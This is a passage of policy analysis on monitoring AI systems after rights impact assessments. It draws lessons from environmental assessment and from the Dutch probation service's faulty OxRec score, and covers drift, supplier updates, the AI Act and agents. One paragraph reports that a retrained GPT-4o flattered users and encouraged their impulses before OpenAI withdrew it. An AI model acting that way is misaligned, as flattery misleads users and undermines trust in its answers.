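The causes of EIA's modest effect on decisions mostly apply to algorithms too. The body that wants the system makes the decision, has often spent money before it does the assessment, and does not need anyone else's consent. Rights law gives the body a stronger legal reason to refuse the system than NEPA does, but Article 27 does not require it to apply the proportionality test. Fewer than one in twenty completed Article 27 assessments will therefore probably lead a public body to abandon a system before testing it on real cases. Assessments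 will much more often lead to changes to inputs, letters to applicants and complaint procedures. Public bodies that abandon systems on rights grounds will usually do so after seeing measured errors or facing public criticism.

The direction of this forecast is more likely to be right than the number. Regulators could not check the forecast from notifications alone, because a deployer that abandons a system partway through the assessment may have no completed assessment to report. Regulators would also have to ask public bodies about the systems they abandoned. The Netherlands Court of Audit could start by asking who stopped each of the 141 discontinued systems in its survey and what evidence they had at the time.

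## What is monitored after approval

Few assessments end in refusal, so what happens after approval matters a lot. Follow-up, widely thought to be the weakest step of EIA, should establish whether the bypass is as quiet as its EIS predicted and whether the highway department built the longer bridge it promised.

When forecasts aren't checked after approval, the reasons are mostly cost and incentives. Once the department has its approval, it would have to pay for another noise survey, and the results could only hurt it. The consultant has been paid and would not welcome an audit, and the official who approved the road would share the blame for any error. Residents would like to know whether the forecast was right, but in the United States they can't sue over one that later proves wrong.

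Many forecasts are also too vague to check. Almost any measurement would be compatible with "Noise at nearby homes will increase slightly." A cautious consultant will avoid a more specific forecast, such as "Two years after opening, night-time noise at the ten nearest homes will be below 50 decibels," because it could turn out to be false. In *Environmental impact assessment*, Lincoln Smith (1991) found that scientists usually had to predict effects on aquatic life without testing the predictions, and urged them to state predictions clearly enough for others to evaluate.

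### Audits of old forecasts

A few researchers have checked the forecasts in impact statements against actual results. In *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (1987), Culhane and two colleagues compared 239 forecasts from a sample of 29 American impact statements with what happened after the agencies had carried out the projects. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third came close to the actual effect without some qualification. Many of the others were so vague that hardly any result could have contradicted them. "Decision Making by Voluminous Speculation", a paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), covers the same subject.

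Ralf Buckley's 1991 Australian audit used a stricter measure. Buckley compared numerical predictions with matching monitoring data and calculated how close the two figures were. If a consultant predicted 50 tonnes of sediment and the river received 100, the prediction was 50% accurate. The average was 44%, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about two. Forecasts were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected. *Who's assessing the assessments*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements, and quotes the ecologist Joanne Treweek's complaint that the lack of monitoring "has greatly hampered the development of predictive methods".

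A later British study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, gives a more favourable picture. The researchers tried to check 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents. They could check 488, and judged 383 of these (78%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. Of all 865 predictions, however, they confirmed only 44%, found 12% inaccurate, and could not check the remaining 44%.

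The British and Australian results are not directly comparable, because "nearly accurate" is a looser standard than Buckley's ratio. Both probably overstate EIA's accuracy somewhat, since a developer that keeps good records may also have commissioned a good study. The evidence is also thin. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional institute for Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), refers to only "a handful of studies" that have tried to verify predictions. The audits establish that a large share of EIA forecasts can't be checked, which leaves forecasters little chance to learn from mistakes, but they do not establish that the forecasts are generally bad.

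### Legal duties and Karkkainen's alternative

From 1987, Dutch law required the authority that approved a project to investigate its actual effects and compare them with the forecasts. The planning researcher Jos Arts found in the 1990s that authorities mostly neglected this duty. No one enforced a deadline, they faced no penalty, and they had little to gain from an evaluation that might show their own decision had rested on a mistake.

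The EU added a monitoring duty when it amended its directive in 2014, and countries had to apply it from May 2017. Countries must ensure that developers carry out the promised mitigation, and must set procedures for monitoring significant harm. What is measured, and for how long, should be in proportion to the project, and authorities may use existing monitoring. This is an improvement on the earlier directive, under which a project could go unmonitored. But countries do not have to publish the results or compare them with the forecasts, so it is hard to say how much the duty has achieved.

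Bradley Karkkainen, who argued that agencies design projects to avoid embarrassing disclosures, proposed a more radical change in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). Karkkainen thought that NEPA required agencies to make impossible predictions before a decision but didn't require them to check whether those predictions came true. He wanted agencies to put less effort into forecasting and more into measuring the results. They would state the effects they expected, monitor the actual effects, and have further mitigation ready in case these were worse.

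An agency can avoid a full EIS if it promises enough mitigation to keep a project's effects below the level of "significant". Karkkainen proposed letting agencies use this shorter route more freely if they made the promises binding and monitored the results, which would give them an incentive to follow up. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality issued non-binding guidance advising agencies to monitor such mitigation.

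One objection to relying on monitoring after approval is that it cannot restore a wetland that has been filled in. Another is that a developer could promise to adapt later to avoid difficult questions now, then lose the monitoring budget to cuts. The first objection is weaker for algorithms, because a model is easier to switch off than a road is to remove. The second applies fully to algorithms, as the Dutch probation service found.

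### The probation service's OxRec score

From 2018, the service's staff had to use OxRec, the score whose status as AI is disputed, whenever they advised prosecutors or judges. The fullest account is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published on 12 February 2026 after ten months of research.

An officer enters 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, income, previous violence, drug misuse and a score for the neighbourhood. The software adds or subtracts a weight for each fact and uses a formula to turn the total into the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, for any offence and for violent offences. It labels the risk of any offence low if the probability is under 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above 50%. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10% and 30%. The result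 goes into the advice to the court, and the Inspectorate found 97 published rulings that mention it.

The Inspectorate read the program code and found three faults:

- The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who were not in prison. Prisoners' risk therefore came out too low and everyone else's too high.
- The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, this accidentally gave them the right formula.
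- The weight for drug problems in the general score was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users scored too low.

These faults were there from the first day, and nobody at the service noticed them in seven years, during which use of OxRec grew to about 43,500 times a year.

The service had also dropped two of the original 15 facts. To avoid direct discrimination, it stopped using each person's migration background and instead gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for having one, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one. It left out severe mental illness because the Dutch validation had no data on it, and the software scored everybody as if they had none. People with psychosis therefore scored lower than the score's designers intended.

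To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each result twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service had done it.

| Risk label | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

### A fifth or a quarter

Newspapers and politicians mostly repeated a different number. The Inspectorate wrote in a press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that the service had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". When a member of parliament asked about this figure, the state secretary gave figures of 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending (Tweede Kamer, *Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*,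 2026).

The 21% and the 6% come from the table. The press release does not explain the quarter, but it may be the share of combinations with at least one wrong label. That share must lie between 21% (if every error about violence coincided with an error about general reoffending) and 27% (if none did), and it would be 26% if the two kinds of error were independent. Alternatively, somebody may have rounded 21% up to a quarter.

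Whichever number is used, it measures combinations of answers, not people. The simulation gives the same weight to a combination that occurs once in ten years as to one that an officer enters every week. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 gives about 9,200 wrong labels a year, but the true figure could be much lower or higher.

Even the direction of the errors is uncertain. The general risk came out too low in 75% of the simulated combinations, and the Inspectorate concluded that the correct label would usually have been higher. But the swap lowered prisoners' scores and raised those of people who were not in prison. Three of the score's four categories for time in prison cover stays of six months or more, so long-term prisoners probably make up a much larger share of the combinations than of the service's actual cases. If most of the people the service assessed were not in prison, it may have overestimated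 risk more often than it underestimated it.

The state secretary attributed the 21% to faults in implementation. That is slightly too simple. The simulation also counts the missing variables, so part of the deviation comes from the decision not to score people on their migration background, which few would want to reverse.

The effect of the incorrect scores on sentences is unknown. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary argued that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a probation officer would have advised with a correct score. This is true of the advice, but the probation service could recalculate the scores if it still has the answers its officers entered. It would then know how many people got a wrong label, and could start with the 97 rulings.

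### What the service had checked

Before introducing OxRec, the service asked the developers to test the score on 15,401 Dutch people. The test showed that OxRec greatly overestimated reoffending in the Netherlands, so the developers lowered everyone's result. OxRec was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from people who didn't than it had been in Sweden. Given one of each, it gave the reoffender the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 75% in the Swedish data and 50% by chance.

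However, this test covered the published model, and the faults were in the service's own software. The formulas were public, so a programmer could have calculated the scores for a few invented cases by hand and compared them with those the software displayed. One prisoner and one suspect would have been enough to reveal the swap. The service also had no plan to retest the score, although it had been collecting suitable data since 2018.

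Human oversight did not help either. An officer who read that a suspect had a 36% chance of reoffending could not see that the figure should have been 30%, particularly since the software did not show the weights. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The software displayed the score just before officers gave their final opinion, which matched the score in 78% of cases. Some of that agreement must come from officers and software considering the same facts, but with agreement that high, officers would probably not have caught a systematic error.

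The possible discrimination was easier to see, and in 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said that the score selected people by social and economic status. Neither explained why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies, which a public body may use only under strict conditions, for example that they substantially improve the prediction. The service had said, as reassurance, that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect makes using the score hard to justify.

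Nobody had assessed OxRec's effects on rights, using the FRAIA or any other method, and there was no DPIA of the score. The service had a DPIA for its advisory process as a whole, but it did not mention the algorithms. The case is therefore a failure of implementation and follow-up, not evidence that rights assessments don't work. A competent FRAIA team would probably have questioned the neighbourhood score. It would not have found the swapped formulas through discussion, but it might have asked who would test the software.

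The Inspectorate told the service's directors about the faults in July 2025. The directors had the swapped formulas repaired that autumn, but the service kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, when the Inspectorate published its findings. The state secretary explained that officers first needed new working arrangements. For example, colleagues now check one another's advice. The service wants to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements. It has commissioned a data protection impact assessment, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

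Seven months is a long time to keep using a score with known faults. The delay also supports the FRAIA's exit plan, because the service could have stopped using OxRec within days if it had written down in 2018 how officers would work without it.

### What the FRAIA and the AI Act require

The FRAIA's questions about monitoring, maintenance, complaints and exit ask only for a plan, and nobody outside the organisation has to check whether it is carried out. The evaluation of ten completed FRAIAs found that responsibility after completion was one of the subjects teams wrote least about.

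The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, and divides the work between deployer and provider:

- The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.
- The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.
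- The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.
- The provider must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

These duties are stronger than anything in NEPA, and a deployer can be fined for ignoring those that apply to it. But most of them take effect only after somebody notices a problem. Under these rules, the probation service would have had no incident to report between 2018 and 2025, because it believed that the score worked. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would not have helped much either. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years, so a body that deleted its logs that soon could not compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

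Dividing the work between supplier and deployer also makes monitoring harder. In the example of the invented municipality, the supplier doesn't know what investigators find in people's homes and the municipality can't inspect the code, so either could overlook a problem that would be plain to someone with both kinds of information. The Act expects deployers to pass on relevant data, but the supplier's instructions largely determine what they look for. If the instructions don't mention false alarms by country of birth, the municipality may never count them. A body that builds its own software has both kinds of information, but nobody else to notice its mistakes.

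The market surveillance authority can demand documents from both, but it has no fixed schedule for doing so.

In its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, examined iTrechter, police software that searches data from number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. As is common, the police did not monitor what the software's hits led to, so nobody could say how many hits officers followed up or how often they found anything. There was also no DPIA. However, a prosecutor must approve each search profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. An expiry date is a crude form of follow-up, but it requires the people who want to keep a profile to ask for it again.

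### The American memorandum

In the US, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025, has a similar effect on federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. The term broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor its performance and any harm. They had a year to comply. After that, they must stop using any system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

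Both the FRAIA and Article 27 lack a deadline followed by a compulsory stop. An agency breaches the memorandum simply by failing to monitor a system, whereas a European deployer has to suspend use only once it suspects a risk. But the agency judges its own compliance and grants its own waivers, and people affected by a system cannot sue under the memorandum. A president can also withdraw the memorandum at any time, while changing the AI Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states.

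The record since April 2026 is hard to judge from outside. Agencies publish inventories of their AI, but a system may disappear from the list because it failed its monitoring, lost its funding or was replaced by a newer product. Finding out whether the rule works would require a list of the systems agencies stopped because of it, with the reason for each.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

A municipality does not have to wait for better rules. Suppose the team has chosen the revised benefit model, without the gaps in the population register, and answers the FRAIA's question about monitoring with "We will evaluate the model regularly and adjust it where necessary." No result could ever show that the municipality had broken this promise. The team could write the following instead:

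| Element | Answer |
|---|---|
| Measure | Investigations that find nothing, per 100 households on social assistance, by country of birth |
| Forecast | 8.2 a year for people born in the Netherlands and 8.2 for people born abroad |
| Threshold | One group's rate is more than twice the other's after three months, or more than 1.25 times after twelve |
| Date | Results published within a month of each check |
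| Owner | The municipal auditor, who reports to the council |
| Consequence | Caseworkers select the files again within a week, until the council approves a restart |

The forecast comes from the team's figures. The revised model produces 656 false alarms among 8,000 households born in the Netherlands and 164 among 2,000 born abroad, or 8.2% of each group. The earlier tables gave 8.5 false alarms per 100 correct files. The municipality can't calculate that rate once the model is running, because it doesn't know which uninvestigated files are correct.

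The threshold is looser at three months because small numbers vary by chance. With about 41 false alarms among people born abroad in the first quarter, there would be about a one in five chance that the two rates differed by a factor of at least 1.25, even if the model treated both groups alike. After a full year, the chance would be about one in a hundred. The original model would still have failed the three-month check, since it wrongly selected 18% of the households of people born abroad and 5.5% of other households.

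The threshold applies in both directions because a bias can reverse, as it did in Amsterdam. The team should also define when an investigation counts as having found nothing, because an investigator under pressure could otherwise record a two-euro correction as a success.

A second forecast should cover the model's benefit. The team expects 180 overpayments per 1,000 investigations, while caseworkers found 120. The team might set 150 as the threshold below which the extra intrusion would no longer be worth it.

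This method has limits. A town with 1,000 households on social assistance would cross the twelve-month threshold by chance in about two years out of five, so small municipalities that use the same model should pool their results. Counting false alarms also doesn't measure the overpayments that the model misses. To measure those, the municipality would have to check some households that nobody suspects. The officials who want the model still choose the threshold, but if they publish it beforehand, a council member can ask why they picked 1.25 rather than 1.1. That is a more useful debate than one about the meaning of "regularly".

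The consequence is the hardest part to make credible. If the municipality has let two caseworkers go to pay for the model, nobody will be there to take over within a week. The municipality would have to keep enough staff who can select files by hand and include their salaries in the cost of the model.

### What deployers will probably monitor

The cost of measurement is the only cause of weak follow-up in EIA that is clearly smaller for algorithms. The lower cost made no difference for OxRec. A test would have taken an afternoon, but nobody ran one because it was no one's job and no one would have faced consequences for skipping it.

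Deployers will probably monitor the technical side of their systems fairly well, including failures, speed and perhaps overall accuracy, because suppliers can automate this and faults annoy staff. They will seldom measure harm to particular groups and compare it with their pre-deployment assessment. Two years after first use, fewer than one in five deployers with an Article 27 assessment will be able to produce such a comparison. Regulators could test this prediction by asking a random sample of deployers for a table of expected and measured errors for each affected group.

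The general direction is very likely right, because the main causes carry over almost unchanged. The one-in-five estimate is much less certain. It would be too low if the AI Office's template asked for a numerical forecast and a date for checking it, which would take the EU very little effort or money.

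## How AI systems change after the assessment

Follow-up compares forecast effects with actual ones, so it works best when the thing assessed has changed little since the forecast. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) assumes that the builder will build roughly what the authority approved, and that the finished project will stay much the same. An inspector who measures noise beside a bypass ten years after it opens is still measuring the road described in the environmental impact statement (EIS), even if more cars use it.

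European law on environmental impact assessment (EIA) relies heavily on the assumption that large new effects require construction. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a new operating permit for Brussels Airport, which residents and the Brussels region had challenged. The court held that renewing a permit is not a "project" that needs an EIA unless it involves works that physically alter the site. This simplification is tolerable for airports and roads, where the assumption is usually true. But an AI system can change a great deal without any construction, and often without the knowledge of the body that assessed it.

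A careful test in 2018 would have found the OxRec score's faults because they were there from the start. But a test done when a system is first used cannot detect changes that happen later.

### How a system drifts from its assessment

The mix of people a system scores may change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the model had begun to raise false alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. A recession could cause similar errors in the invented municipality's benefit model by bringing in former shopkeepers with irregular incomes, who were rare in its training data.

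The developer may retrain the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that results from its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

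A supplier may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its coding answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Critics pointed out that the June code was not necessarily worse, since the model had often just put formatting marks around it. But a public body's software would still have failed if it expected the old format.

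Officials may start using a system's output for a new purpose. The American COMPAS score was meant to help decide what treatment and supervision an offender needs, but some judges also saw it at sentencing. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw a high score and imposed two years in state prison. One of the score's creators then testified that it had not been designed for sentencing, and the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months.

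Staff may come to rely on a system more or less than they did at first. From 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their practice at first and then gradually returned to their old habits. Reliance can also grow. Gerards and colleagues warn in the FRAIA's guidance that employees can lose skills through automation, and a caseworker who has not chosen files for three years may no longer recognise a bad selection.

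Finally, a system's decisions can affect the data it later learns from. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the published method behind PredPol, a crime-forecasting program that several American police forces used, to drug-crime records from Oakland. They assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent them. The program then rated it increasingly likely that crime was concentrated in those places. This simulation shows that such a loop is possible, but not how often one occurs. The benefit model has a related problem. It finds 200 of the 400 overpayments, and a retrained version will learn nothing from the other 200 unless someone investigates them for another reason.

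A change to one system can also affect another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical hospital example. One model estimates how risky an operation will be, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first model's supplier recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second model, which nobody has altered, now receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

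### Two illustrations

Suppose that a supplier updates the benefit model every month. Each update has a 5% chance of materially changing the error rates, whatever the other updates did. The 5% is invented, since nobody has measured it for public-sector systems. The chance that none of the first 12 updates has changed the error rates is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

After one year, the assessment has a 54% chance of still fitting the system. After the three years of the municipality's contract, the chance is 16%. A later update might cancel the effect of an earlier one, which would make these figures slightly too pessimistic. If each update had only a 1% chance of making the assessment outdated, the chance that it still fits after a year would be 89%. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance per update, which suppliers could estimate but deployers usually can't.

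The second illustration concerns how long a municipality would take to notice a change. Suppose that the model wrongly selects 10% of the households of people born abroad, and that the figure rises to 15%. The municipality compares a period before the change with one after it. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change that did not happen, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that did. The usual formula gives the number of cases it needs in each period:

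(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

If the model scores every household once a year, the invented municipality, with 2,000 households of people born abroad, collects 680 cases in about four months. A town with 200 such households needs 3.4 years for each period, or almost seven years for both. In practice it would need even longer, because many of the same households would appear every year and add less information than new ones. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 cases per period, but the town would still need a year to collect each set.

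In the two illustrations combined, the supplier would update the model about 40 times in the 3.4 years the small town needs to measure the model's errors once. The town would be averaging the errors of about 40 versions, most of which it no longer uses. Small public bodies therefore cannot rely on their own live results to detect the effect of an update.

### Supplements, updates and modifications

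American environmental law requires an agency to supplement its EIS if it makes substantial changes to a project that matter for the environment, or if significant new information appears. The central regulations that contained this rule are no longer in force, but the rule survives in Supreme Court decisions and in agencies' own procedures. In a 1989 case about a partly built dam in Oregon, the Court held that an agency must take a hard look at new information but need not write a supplement every time. It reasoned that agencies could otherwise never reach a final decision.

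The duty to supplement an EIS also ends when the federal action ends. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), campaigners argued that the Bureau of Land Management had to supplement the EIS for a land-use plan because many more people were driving off-road vehicles on the land. The Court disagreed because the action was approving the plan, which the Bureau had already done. The law required no new study even though the use of the land had changed from what was assessed, as the use of an algorithm might.

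Article 27 of the AI Act is better on this point because it requires the deployer to keep its assessment up to date for as long as it uses the system. But the deployer decides whether anything has changed. A rise in false alarms from 10% to 15% would change the specific risks of harm, yet a deployer that does not count false alarms would not notice the rise. The article also does not clearly require the deployer to send the update to the regulator.

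The way an assessment expresses risk affects whether it goes out of date. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a separate European Commission method for EU-funded researchers, which uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right and no numerical scores. A risk that rose from 10% to 15% could easily stay at the same level. The format of Article 27 assessments is still open, and the Commission is collecting comments on a draft questionnaire (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). If the questionnaire asked for the model's version number and its last measured error rates, outdated assessments would be much easier to spot.

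The AI Act also addresses later changes through the concept of substantial modification. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's technical and organisational requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. This seems to imply that the deployer needs a new Article 27 assessment before using it, though the article does not state this explicitly. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the provider of the new system and takes on a provider's duties.

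CERRE describes several changes that might or might not count as substantial modifications, using the example of a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the software each year on recent applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups. It might use the supplier's settings page to change the weights and lower the cut-off. Or the supplier might replace the underlying general-purpose model. Each of these changes can alter who gets a job. It would be just as unclear whether the municipality had made a substantial modification if it set its model to select 1,500 files a year instead of 1,000, which would lead to many more needless investigations without changing the code.

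Planned changes do not require a new conformity assessment, so providers have a reason to describe their future plans broadly, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A provider that lists "periodic retraining and model upgrades" in its first assessment may avoid most later ones, although its changes must still stay within the limits it originally assessed. The effect will depend largely on how precisely regulators make providers state those limits. American medical regulators already approve plans for future changes to AI devices, and expect manufacturers to specify which changes they will make and how they will test them.

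| Legal answer | Who judges whether it applies | Gradual drift | Silent supplier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA supplement | The agency, then possibly a court | No duty once the federal action is complete | Little equivalent, since agencies usually know when a project changes |
| Article 27 update | The deployer | Duty applies only if the deployer notices | Same, and the deployer may not know which version it uses |
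| Substantial modification | The provider, or whoever makes the change | Does not apply, since nobody has changed the system | Applies unless the provider planned the update or it leaves compliance and purpose unaffected |

None of these rules handles drift well. A substantial modification requires someone to change the system, so a shift in the population, caseworkers' habits or the data from another office does not count. The provider's duty to monitor its product after sale may partly help, if deployers send it the right figures. The Act's later deadline for older systems with an unchanged design worsens the problem, because the conditions in which those systems operate still change.

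### General-purpose models and agents

All these problems are harder with general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Gerards and colleagues concede in the FRAIA that it is usually impossible to know what data such a model learned from, how the training went or what bias it contains. A team that doesn't know the data cannot answer several questions in the second part of the form. The FRAIA also says that an assessment needs a system with a clear purpose, which general-purpose AI rarely has. Without a clear purpose, the team cannot complete the rights test either.

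Gerards and colleagues advise teams to write down concrete uses, each with its own goal, then look for bias in the output, since they can't inspect the training. Teams should also, they say, consider how to confine the model to those uses. This is probably the best advice available, but the resulting assessment covers only the uses the team thought of. For example, a municipality might assess an assistant for summarising letters, and a caseworker might later paste in ten files and ask which household looks most suspicious. The caseworker would then be using the same software for fraud detection, which nobody has assessed.

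The Dutch government takes this risk seriously. In March 2026 van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, in *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance*, answered civil servants' questions about VLAM-chat, a chatbot that a government IT service offers to ministries. The service did not design VLAM-chat for high-risk uses, and each ministry has to stop its staff from using it for them. A ministry that does use it for one becomes the provider of a high-risk system and would need technical documentation that may not exist. Even if the documentation exists, the ministry may be unable to get it, partly because an original provider that has ruled out high-risk uses does not have to hand it over.

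The rule gives ministries a strong reason to train their staff and restrict the chatbot. It also gives them a reason not to check too closely how staff use it, because finding a high-risk use creates a lot of work. Van Ham and colleagues give the example of an employee who has software for drafting replies to job applicants and also asks it to judge the candidates. A ministry would learn of this only by checking conversations or asking staff.

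The law is unsettled on when ordinary help becomes a high-risk use. CERRE gives the example of staff who rank job candidates themselves but have a chatbot summarise the CVs. It worries that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary users into providers. The worry is reasonable, but it also suits the companies among CERRE's members that sell such systems. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that put more of the burden on those companies. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be taken to intend them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising suggests them.

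Governments are adopting these models quickly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 the year before. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to give federal agencies its business version of ChatGPT for a year at one dollar per agency. At that price, as with the free police software in New Orleans, nobody has to approve a large purchase.

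A government agency can put AI to a new use with little work, as a case from 2025 illustrates. ProPublica reported that an engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs had used general-purpose models to pick out contracts to cancel. The program gave the models only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The models valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Without AI, sorting thousands of contracts would have required a team or an outside supplier, and so a budget and probably a tender. Someone usually asks whether an assessment is necessary during budgeting or tendering.

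Agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, take this further. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would help the British government build an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with support for people looking for work. An assistant that explains a training scheme has a modest effect on people's rights. The effect would be much larger if it also filled in an application and left out a fact that decides whether the person qualifies.

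CERRE points out that an agent connected to an organisation's systems may end up contributing to a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. The AI Act's rule on changed purposes is written as if a person makes the change. The draft guidelines may help, because according to the law firm Arthur Cox they also cover agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. But the high-risk label depends on the purpose, and the deployer still has to discover that the agent is pursuing it.

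### Testing, pausing and switching off

Software also has advantages over construction projects, because tests on past cases are as useful for an update as they are before a purchase. These tests largely solve the small town's problem with live results, because the old and new versions score the same files and differences between households no longer blur the comparison. Suppose the new version wrongly selects 7% of households that the old one left alone, and stops selecting 2% that the old one wrongly selected, again a net rise of five percentage points. About 280 old files with known outcomes would be enough to detect that rise, compared with 680 new cases in each of two periods, and the test might take a day rather than seven years.

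If the old files come only from past investigations, they contain few households that nobody suspected. A town that still tests on files from 2024 in 2029 will also miss changes in its population, and a supplier that knows the files could tune its model to them. The town would need to add new cases regularly, including some chosen at random, and withhold part of the collection from the supplier. Several towns that use the same product could share this work.

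A public body can also run a system in the background, recording its output while people decide as before. This shows how often the model disagrees with caseworkers, but to find out who was right, the body must investigate some of the households that only the model selected. The trial also cannot show how caseworkers will behave once they see the scores. Amsterdam's model performed worse in its live pilot than in earlier tests, so good results on old files or in a background trial are not enough reason to go ahead.

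Once a system is in use, a municipality can continuously count its errors and stop using it if errors rise. A Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis model, and OpenAI began to withdraw a model that flattered users after three days. Both could do this because they had a workable alternative. The hospital's doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the model, and OpenAI still had the previous version.

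Many public bodies will find it hard to leave a supplier or return to an earlier version of a system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how customers who have fitted their data, security and staff skills to one supplier's products face heavy costs if they leave. A supplier may also have withdrawn the old version of a hosted model, making it impossible to go back. Contracts could require suppliers to keep the previous version available for several months, though this would add to the cost.

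Switching a system off does not undo the harm it has already caused. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without any human review. The state demanded repayment with heavy penalties and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. A later review of some 22,000 automatic decisions found that 93% were wrong. The state ended the automatic decisions in 2015 but did not agree to a $20 million settlement with victims until 2022, by which time some had gone bankrupt. The Dutch families in the childcare benefits scandal also waited years for compensation, which cannot undo the effects of poverty on some of their children's early lives.

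A change to an AI system's code is easier to reverse than its effects, so a team should assess the two separately. A municipality can reverse both if the model recommends which streets to sweep, but only the code if the model stops people's benefits. It could make the effects easier to reverse by continuing payments during an investigation, so that a bad update causes a few months of worry rather than an eviction.

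### Expiry dates, triggers and living documents

Some harms will escape any assessment, even a repeated one. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, the researcher Christian Sandvig doubted that anyone could have foreseen many of the harms behind recent algorithm scandals. If Sandvig is right, some of the effort should shift from forecasting harms to noticing and correcting them, as Karkkainen proposed for NEPA. Three kinds of proposal try to make this shift.

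The simplest solution is an approval that expires. American law has had a mild version of this since 2023 for environmental assessments of whole programmes. An agency can rely on an assessment for five years, after which it must re-evaluate the analysis before using it again. Five years is too long for AI systems. On the assumptions above, even with a two-year term, an assessment of the model that is updated monthly would have a 71% chance of being out of date before it expired.

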